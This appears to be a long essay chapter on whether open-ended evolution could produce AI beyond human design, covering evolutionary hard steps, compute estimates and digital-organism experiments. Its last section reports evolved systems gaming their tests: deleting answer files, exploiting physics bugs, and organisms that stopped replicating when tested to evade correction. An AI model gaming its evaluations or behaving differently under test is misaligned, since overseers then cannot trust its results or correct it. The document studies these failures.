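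Convergence also can't show that the starting point was ordinary, because the worm may have had some lucky feature that made all the later brains possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. In slides on the same problem, Shulman concludes that at least one of three things must be true: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once nervous systems exist, the step up to it from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain unusually easy to extend.

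More recent work makes an early accident somewhat less likely. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) reports evidence that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice on Earth, whereas Shulman and Bostrom wrote that they evolved only once. Most of the molecular machinery of nerve cells is older than nervous systems, and organisms without nerves used it to sense their surroundings. Luck could still have played a part in producing that machinery.

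### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution provides another clue. An evolutionary step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet remains habitable. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years both take about 15 minutes, because anybody who spent much longer on either ran out of time. Those who succeed also have about as much time left at the end as they spent on each hard lock. A successful lock-picker with plenty of time to spare therefore probably didn't face many hard locks.

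Earth is about 4.54 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*, so among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it evolves as early as it did here is

(4.54 / 5.64)^*n*.

This probability is about 52 per cent for three hard steps, 22 per cent for seven, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on hundreds of hard steps. By the same reasoning, probably no more than one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

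The calculation limits only the number of hard steps. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would have left the same timing as one with odds of one in ten. So the record counts against many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but not against a single, extremely improbable step.

### Why most lineages stayed simple

Barron and colleagues propose five major changes in how nervous systems route information:

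| Type of nervous system | Examples | Route of information | Some of what it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydras, jellyfish, corals | Local links from sensors to muscles, with no brain | Fast coordination of a larger body, simple learning |
| Centralized | Nematodes, flatworms | From the senses through a brain to the body | Combining several senses, generalizing |
| Recurrent | Insects | Loops that feed results back to earlier stages | Working memory, selective attention |
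| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Many loops working in parallel | Prediction over several timescales, refining skills through practice |
| Reflective | Humans | Routes that the brain can represent and change | Complex plans, efficient use of symbolic language |

The laminated type of brain appears in both vertebrates and octopuses, so they may have converged in how their brains are organized as well as in their behaviour. This matters because a clever animal could have a kind of brain that can't evolve greater intelligence, much as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence.

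Natural selection acts only on present benefits, so the later benefits of a new kind of brain don't explain why it appeared. Barron and colleagues suggest that each change began as a more efficient way of doing an existing job. For instance, a network with loops can use the same cells several times, where a network without loops would need extra layers and more energy. The new layout then made it possible for new abilities to evolve. This is one way around the problem of a test that gives no credit for partial success, since selection can favor a change for its efficiency long before the change contributes to intelligence. However, brains don't fossilize, and Barron and colleagues offer this only as an account of how the changes could have happened.

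They also describe the changes as "cumulative but not progressive". Each depended on earlier ones, but the animals with simpler brains did not die out or catch up. A nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complicated animal. A honeybee learns its way around after a few short flights, and its life is too short for greater flexibility to be of much use. Large brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but accounts for 20 per cent of its daily energy use. Most living things have no neurons at all. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people.

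An open environment doesn't push everything in it towards intelligence. If programs evolved under the ecosystem scenario, most of them would probably stay small and easy to copy. This is only partly reassuring, because the warning depends on just one lineage becoming intelligent, and on Earth one did. But anyone who wants intelligence from such an environment must either wait for a rare lineage or breed for intelligence by deliberately rewarding it.

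### Twelve populations of bacteria

Nobody can rerun the history of life, but in 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began repeating evolution on a small scale by founding twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day his laboratory transferred 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask containing a small, fixed amount of glucose. The bacteria multiplied a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose ran out. The researchers froze samples every 500 generations so that they could later revive the ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

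The bacteria kept improving even though their conditions never changed. By generation 50,000 they grew about 70 per cent faster than the original strain when the two competed in the same flask. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that the gains had slowed, but that a curve with no upper limit fitted them better than one that levels off.

Around generation 31,500, one population evolved the ability to absorb citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The flasks had always contained citrate, and with this new food the population's numbers rose severalfold. The other eleven populations also had citrate in their flasks but did not evolve the ability. In 2008 Blount, Borland and Lenski reported restarting evolution from the frozen samples to see whether the change would happen again. It did, but only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Some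 earlier mutation had evidently made the change more likely, although nobody watching at the time could have known its importance.

The long wait also depended on what the experiment rewarded. In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported obtaining dozens of citrate-using strains within 12 to 100 generations by selecting directly for that ability. A breeder who knows what to reward can therefore sometimes produce a trait tens of thousands of generations sooner. Citrate was an easy case, though, because *E. coli* already had a gene for transporting it and mainly needed to switch that gene on in the presence of oxygen. Testing whether a bacterium can live on citrate is also simple.

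Lenski's bacteria kept improving for a very long time without an open environment, so continued improvement in a population of evolving programs would not show that an open environment had helped.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems have performed since the first ones appeared. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.) That was about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the nematode as the average ancestor, at 10^4 operations per second, and assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. The total is

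10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations.

Nematodes, which are tiny worms, dominate the sum because there are so many of them. Seven billion humans, at Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations per second each, together perform about 7 × 10^24 per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25.

Shulman and Bostrom earlier imagined a computer that repeats a billion years of evolution in one year, and calculated that it would need 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total would be 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. The range is wide mainly because a detailed simulation of a neuron can take ten billion times as much computation as a crude one. The lower end looks too low even on their own assumptions. They count 10^25 neurons, which have to run a billion times faster than in nature. At one operation per neuron for each simulated second, this comes to 10^34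 operations per second instead of 10^31.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a later draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates how much computation the energy that Earth receives from the Sun could have powered. It gives upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 operations at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 at that of the whole body. These figures deserve caution, because all the sunlight that has reached Earth in 600 million years would power something like 10^47 operations at the brain's efficiency. These much smaller upper bounds make sense only if they count just the small fraction of that energy that passes through animals.

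As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an actual AI system was about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Cotra's figure exceeds it by a factor of

10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14.

If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would close this gap in about 20 years (ln(2 × 10^14) / ln 5). Ahuja and Schmidt's lowest bound would shorten this by one year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites slower growth, 3.6-fold a year, which gives about 26 years.

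Neither number is a good forecast, because growth at these rates probably can't last that long. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 operations would need 10^29 joules, or about a billion years of the world's present electricity production. Companies can't close such a gap by spending more, so nearly all the improvement would have to come from more efficient hardware or a search that needs fewer operations.

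The sum also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that nobody can calculate what a neuron does without knowing what the animal sees and touches, just as a program that learns Go needs a board as well as a player. He doesn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. The video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, so running one copy for 10^16 seconds would add only 5 × 10^27 operations, far too few to affect the total. Simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere could take vastly more. If the environment required as much computation as the brains, the total would double, which adds about five months at fivefold annual growth. If it required ten billion times as much as the brains, it would add 14 years.

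The selection effect could further increase the computation needed. If Earth was one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved, simulating one planet would probably not be enough, and the total would have to include all the simulations in which intelligence did not evolve.

There are also good reasons to think 10^41 is too high. Much of natural selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Animal populations, whose size depended on ecology, were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and animals often survived by chance. Shulman and Bostrom think a designed environment that rewards abstract reasoning could work better than a copy of nature. They say that, for all anyone knows, such improvements could together lower the figure by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Achieving this would still require a reliable test of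 progress towards general intelligence.

Today's AI systems mostly avoid the search by learning from what people have already produced, which evolution could not do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion pieces of text, which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. A human brain also learns with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra estimates that it performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, and the largest training run of September 2025 used 500 times as many. This comparison is too favorable to the machine, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

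Cotra gave the evolutionary figure little weight. She put about 80 per cent on less computation than evolution used being enough with the methods of 2020, 10 per cent on a similar amount being needed, and 10 per cent on more. As evidence that less could be enough, she cited AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar would have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. According to Astral Codex Ten, better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient every year since 2020, whereas Cotra had assumed an annual improvement of about 30 per cent. These gains make a faithful rerun of evolution look less necessary, but they come from designing better training methods, so they don't support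 the claim that evolution goes further than design.

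## Experiments with self-copying computer programs

An ordinary computer can run a simple kind of evolution, although repeating the evolution of animals in a computer is not feasible. The evolving population consists of digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. Copies inherit their parent's code, copying errors introduce variation, and limited memory and processor time lead to selection. Researchers can save every ancestor, which biologists working with fossils can't do, and restart the same history with one condition changed. The experiments are therefore a fairly direct test of whether evolution in an open environment achieves more than design.

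### The life of a digital organism

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, introduced Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, wrote one organism by hand, 80 instructions long, and left it to run. It reproduces in four steps:

1. It searches memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
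2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It copies its instructions into the block one at a time. About once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, Tierra flips a bit in the copy, which turns one instruction into another.
4. It releases the copy, which gets a simulated processor of its own. Both programs then go on to reproduce.

The first round takes 839 steps. The organisms take turns on the real processor, and once the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. It mostly removes the oldest, but it removes organisms that keep causing errors sooner. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 organisms fill the memory and compete for space and processor time. Ray wrote no test of what a good organism should do, so the surroundings determine the fitness function.

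Each organism in Tierra can write only to its own block of memory and the block it is copying itself into. But it can read and run instructions anywhere in memory, which led to most of the results that made Tierra famous.

### Parasites, and then a plateau

In Ray's ancestor program, instruction 42 is part of the marker for the copying routine. A single flipped bit turns that marker into the one for the organism's end. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those 45, which leaves out the copying routine. Its offspring can't reproduce alone, but when they search for the missing routine, the search continues into neighbouring memory, where they find another organism's routine and run it. These offspring are parasites, and they reproduce quickly because they are so short. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. They died off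 when their hosts became rare, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Some organisms evolved resistance to parasites, some parasites evolved a way round it, and then hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite's processor then copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and in the closely related populations that remained, organisms evolved that could reproduce only beside their own kind. Programs of 27 instructions later exploited these organisms by sitting between two of them and intercepting control as it passed from one to the other.

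Ray designed none of these ways of life, so Tierra is good evidence that selection without a written fitness function can find strategies its designer didn't put there. It gives little support for a trend towards intelligence, because the parasites succeeded by discarding code.

The novelty also slowed. In Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion steps, the settings favoured neither long nor short organisms. Lengths stayed near 80 for at least 178 million steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800. They had not settled in a higher or lower range when he wrote. Ray called this open-ended evolution, but admitted that it fell far short of his goal, a burst of new forms like the one at the start of the Cambrian period. In the later 1990s he spread Tierra across a network of computers, but the burst still didn't come. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, quote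 the researcher Tim Taylor's 2002 verdict that most such systems could produce only "more-of-the-same" innovations.

Copying errors limited how long Tierra's organisms could grow. At the rates Ray used, a program of 80 instructions picks up an average of 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy. A program of 1,000 instructions picks up 0.4 to 1, so only about 37 to 67 per cent of its copies are perfect. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their typical length rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. The error rate had stayed the same as the organisms grew, and Ray suspected that the additional copying errors caused the extinctions.

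### Avida and the value of simpler tasks

Richard Lenski, who ran the long experiment with bacteria, also worked with Avida, a system in which organisms can earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how a function that needs many cooperating parts could evolve. They chose EQU, which takes two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever the strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms have only one logic instruction, "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five nand operations, plus instructions that move the data between them.

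Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing. Avida rewarded organisms with extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions, and the rewards multiplied. Performing either of the two easiest functions doubled an organism's processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism that performed all nine therefore ran about 34 million (2^25) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

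| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that failed tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, more than the 12.2 million tried where all nine functions earned rewards. But they got no reward for partial success, as in the puzzle of the 100 switches. At least one population evolved EQU no matter which one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary.

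Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor, in an organism with 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed EQU. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the organism's expected rate of reproduction. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that accepts only changes that do no harm, like the one in the switch example, would have rejected it. A population can sometimes get past a harmful mutation because a poor variant may survive long enough to mutate again.

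### Organisms with neural networks

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, which he described in 1994, comes closer to the brain-like machine of the warning than Tierra or Avida, which contain nothing resembling a brain. Its organisms live on a flat plain and get energy from food or from killing and eating one another. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes their brains. Each brain is a neural network that receives an image of the scene in front of the organism and controls seven actions: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, lighting up and focusing. Genes set the network's layout and how fast it learns. During the organism's life, the network adjusts its connections by Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together.

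Yaeger's organisms evolved to flock, forage and avoid attacks, according to his page *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology*. Separate species also seemed to form, though *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) notes that his evidence for them was a qualitative description. Networks that learn can thus evolve useful behaviour without a written fitness function.

But these brains were tiny. The networks in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) had roughly 50 to 200 neurons, compared with 302 in the nematode *C. elegans* and about a million in a honeybee. Insects also flock, forage and flee, none of which requires reasoning or language.

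*Passive and Driven Trends* compared normal evolution in Polyworld with runs in which births and deaths happened at the same times but to organisms picked at random. Selection favoured more complex neural networks in some circumstances and stable complexity in others. This resembles the natural record, in which most lineages stayed simple. Thinking uses energy in Polyworld, as it does in nature, so a bigger brain spreads only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it uses.

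### How to tell whether evolution is open-ended

A population can keep changing by chance alone, without adapting. Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard use activity statistics to try to separate adaptation from chance by measuring persistence. The researcher picks a type of component, such as a genotype, and gives each component of that type a counter that rises for as long as it survives. A second simulation, called the neutral shadow, has the same number of births and deaths, but chance determines which organisms reproduce and die. If hardly any component in the shadow lasts for 100 time steps, one that lasts longer than that in the real run has probably survived because it was useful.

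If *D* is the number of components present and *a*ᵢ the count for component *i*, the average activity is

*Ā* = (1/*D*) × Σ *a*ᵢ.

Evolution counts as unbounded if new components keep passing the threshold while *D* or *Ā* keeps growing. In 1998 Bedau, Snyder and Packard found that the fossil record met this test and that Echo, a simulated ecosystem by John Holland, did not. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his system, Geb, met it. Geb's organisms have neural networks and compete directly, without a written fitness function.

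Passing the test means less than it might seem to. In 2005 Andrew Stout and Lee Spector showed that a deliberately simple and unlifelike system could also pass. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers choose the components arbitrarily, and that the counters don't detect when a component takes on a new function.

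MODES, a set of measures that Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, first excludes every organism whose lineage soon dies out. It then measures four things separately among the rest: how much the population changes, how many types are new, how complex the most complex organism is and how diverse the population is. López-Díaz and colleagues object that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. Their alternative gives a high score to a system that keeps returning to several different long-lasting patterns. They tried it on networks of 100 on-off units. Because the units are fixed in advance, it can't detect the appearance of a new kind of part.

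None of these measures shows whether the novelty is of a kind that could lead anywhere. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, separates three kinds of open-endedness by what continues to appear:

| Kind | What continues to appear | Example in nature | Example among simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | New combinations or values of existing features | A different number of vertebrae | Limbs of a new length |
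| Expansive | New forms of a familiar kind of behaviour | A species that occupies a new niche | Legs, where creatures only slithered before |
| Transformational | New kinds of behaviour | Vision, winged flight | Flight, where creatures only moved on land before |

How a novelty is classified under Taylor's scheme depends on the description one starts with. If that description covers only programs that copy themselves, Tierra's first parasite was at least an expansive novelty. But an open-ended system has to keep producing novelties of that kind, and Tierra soon went back to variations on what it already had. In the Avida experiment, the researchers chose the goal, EQU, in advance. Geb has the best result on the activity test, but that test measures survival, so it can't be used to determine which of Taylor's kinds a novelty belongs to.

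Researchers have not agreed on a standard test for open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, define it by what an observer finds novel and can learn from. Soros and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the challenge was far from fully solved.

### Why most of these worlds stall

Size is part of the problem. Packard and colleagues report Channon's finding that the most complex organism in Geb becomes more complex if he enlarges the world and raises the limit on neurons together. But the increase is only logarithmic, so faster computers help very little. If a world of length 100 supports a complexity of 2 on some scale, a complexity of 4 needs a length of 10,000, and 8 needs 100 million.

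A fixed set of rules imposes a harder limit, which enlarging the simulated world would not remove. Once an Avida organism performs all nine functions, the system has no further task to reward, and the organism can gain an advantage only by copying itself faster. Polyworld creatures can evolve larger and wiser brains, but they will never pick up a stone, because no neuron controls such an action and the plain has no stones.

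Natural evolution escaped such limits partly because its materials have properties that an organism is not yet using. For example, a molecule used in digestion might also absorb light, and a mutation could then make an organism that had dealt only with chemicals respond to light. Taylor calls such links transdomain bridges and considers them one route to expansive and transformational novelty. Another route is to have building blocks that can do things together that none of them can do alone. He argues that the usual Darwinian ingredients help only with exploratory open-endedness, and that the stronger kinds depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world. People who want the stronger kinds therefore have to design a richer world, and nobody knows how rich it must be.

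### Copying without an ancestor

Ray and Lenski both started with organisms that could already reproduce. For *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead filled a memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nobody scored them. Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds.

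Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover by self-copying programs within 128 rounds, so lucky starting conditions didn't explain the takeovers. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copying mostly arose from programs modifying themselves and one another.

A later paper from an overlapping team at Google undercuts that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognizes a self-copying program before it spreads. With interacting programs, the first one appeared after an average of 5 million programs. They then stopped the interaction and changed programs at random:

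| How the random bytes are chosen | Programs tested, replacing every byte | Programs tested, changing 1 byte in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Half instructions, half inert values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, but favouring a value that helps a program locate its neighbour | 94,000 | 990,000 |

Random change can therefore find self-copying programs faster than interaction does, but only after a person has adjusted the odds. These programs still need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues prevented longer copied passages from building up gradually out of shorter ones, self-copying programs still appeared but no longer took over. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search decades earlier.

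Whether self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of it, both much longer than the first ones to arise in other languages.

Ray had doubted that the machine code of real computers could support much evolution, because almost any mutation breaks a program. But when the researchers simulated the Z80, a commercial processor, self-copying programs also arose in its instruction set. Early versions copied themselves through a roundabout use of memory, and programs that used the Z80's instructions for moving whole blocks of data later replaced them. Ray's other reason for using a simulated computer, which still holds, was his fear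 that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing.

### What the designers supplied

People wrote the copying routine in Tierra and Avida, and critics can object that this was arguably the hardest part. The experiments with random programs largely answer this objection, although a designer still supplied a language with an instruction for copying a byte. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions, also stays fixed. The origin of copying matters less for AI, because any computer can already copy a file.

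The objection about rewards is more serious. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer about biology, but as evidence about AI, Avida belongs to the breeder scenario, because people chose the goal and a graded series of simpler tasks leading up to it. They didn't have to know the route, as the populations with missing rewards show, but they had to know what counted as a simpler task of the same kind. Nobody has such a series for general intelligence. Even the people who set the rewards didn't have full control, since organisms in another Avida experiment evolved to behave differently when tested.

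Tierra and Polyworld had no list of tasks, but their designers still influenced which organisms survived. Ray's rule for sharing processor time determined whether short or long organisms had the advantage. In early Polyworld runs, whenever the population reached its maximum, the simulator used a rough measure of fitness to choose which organisms to kill. *Passive and Driven Trends* dropped this rule because it might bias the results, and instead made every action use more energy as the population grew.

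Avida also allows a small comparison between evolved and human-written programs. The researchers' own program for EQU had 19 instructions, while the evolved organisms needed a median of 28 for the same function. One organism seemed to need only 17, but it contained backup instructions that hid the true number. Evolution found many working solutions to a problem that people already understood, but none was clearly better than the one people had written.

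Self-copying programs have evolved strategies their designers didn't plan, particularly when nobody set a goal. They have also evolved a complex function chosen by the experimenters, who rewarded simpler functions too. No system described here has progressed to harder and harder intellectual tasks without a list of rewards, and none has outperformed the best designed program at such a task. So these experiments don't support the claim that evolution in an open environment goes further than design, but they can't refute it either, because their worlds are so small and offer so little to discover.

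## Reports of evolved systems that defeated their designers' tests

An evolved system can outwit its designers even if they could have built one just as good. Since the 1990s, researchers have described experiments in which a system earned a high score in a way they had not foreseen and often did not want. Like doctors' case reports on unusual patients, each account describes something that happened but has no comparison group.

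### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In the best-known case, Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, a task that many people thought impossible. He described the work in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), a paper for a 1996 conference. He used a reconfigurable chip with 64 × 64 cells, whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit evolved in a corner of 10 × 10 cells, which 1,800 bits described completely. A clock or a timing component would have made the task easy, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

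He started with 50 random circuits. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone and measured its output. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged, and the rest came from recombining and mutating high-ranking circuits. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations of 50 circuits take about two weeks.

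Thompson had to revise the scoring before this succeeded. An earlier version registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score and evolution made no progress. He also found that a circuit could get a small score by connecting its input straight to its output. Evolution would have got stuck there, so he adjusted the formula to give such circuits zero.

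The best circuit of generation 5,000 separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. To identify them, a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely impaired the circuit's performance, even though the result that cell calculated was not used anywhere (two of the circuit's signals did pass through the cell on other wires). Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, add that the timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

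Thompson's circuit arguably outwitted its designer in the first sense, by outperforming him at a task. He thought a person would need much more silicon to do the same, though he admitted that a genius designer might prove him wrong. The circuit did what he wanted, so it didn't cheat. But he had tested it on only one patch of one chip, and it depended on that patch. When he moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore its perfect score. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

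In a later experiment, described in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved a pulse generator on a modern chip and copied it to three others of the same make and model. The copies produced no output on two of the chips and a completely different frequency on the third.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he gave evolution only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When he rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on, so he decided to reward any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

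*F* = *a* + *k* × *r* × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *T* the target, *r* the lowest measured frequency divided by the highest, and *k* a constant. A perfectly steady signal at the target makes *r* equal to 1 and the bracket equal to 25,000. The computer took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, so a signal had to look steady only for that long.

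Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The circuit board's tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs. This is the makeshift radio in Bostrom's example. It outwitted Layzell in the second sense, by satisfying his test without doing what he meant.

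The radio also shows a difficulty with rewarding partial success, since every intermediate reward is another test that a system can pass without doing what its designers intended.

### Falling towers and missing files

Researchers mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked on mailing lists for first-hand accounts. They received 90 and chose 32 for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018; journal version 2020).

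In one of the oldest accounts, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and the fitness function measured their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a stiff pole 20 metres high topples, its middle moves 10 metres sideways, so it averages 1 metre per second over the test without taking a step. Some creatures added a somersault to get further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

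Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. The program updated their motion in small time steps with a simple method that becomes inaccurate when things move fast. Swimmers that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from the accumulated errors and shot through the water. Sims (1994) warned that any bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

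Fixing the test sometimes produced a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, and first rewarded the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and turned over as it fell, so the block that had started lowest ended up high in the air.

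GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, giving more offspring to those that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and tested whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and because of the way the researchers had written the test, that program and all the others then received perfect scores.

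Four shorter accounts in the collection follow the same pattern:

| What the researchers wanted | What the test rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A good player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Winning | Moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |
| Software to brake a landing aircraft gently | Low force on the aircraft and pilot | Forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero |
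| A new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | Every atom at the same point |
| Neural networks that learn which items are poisonous | Eating food and refusing poison | Networks that alternated, because the researchers had presented food and poison alternately |

All of these systems outwitted the researchers in the second sense. Lo and Zhao's result about wrong targets suggests that a faster search would only have found the same answers sooner.

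### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms comes closest to the third sense of "outwit", acting against the designers' wishes and avoiding correction. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to keep them from evolving faster replication, which would have confused his results. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

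Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs during the test, but they replicated quickly everywhere else.

Deleting the mutants that failed the test was enough to produce this behaviour, and the organisms didn't need to know that a test existed. Suppose 1,000 mutants would all replicate faster in the main population, but one also has a mutation that makes it stop replicating when it receives the test inputs. The test removes the other 999, and the survivor's descendants inherit both traits.

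Ofria then varied the inputs, but the replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. One that skipped them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

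Ofria used the test to correct the population, and for a time the organisms evaded it. But they had evaded only one fixed procedure, and they could not stop him from changing it. A system that avoided correction more generally would have to cope with procedures its ancestors had never encountered.

### Is evolution cleverer than its designers?

The chemist Leslie Orgel's saying "Evolution is cleverer than you are", recorded in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Leslie Eleazer Orgel*, seems to fit these cases well. Lehman and colleagues similarly conclude that people should expect evolution to "surprise, delight, and even outwit us".

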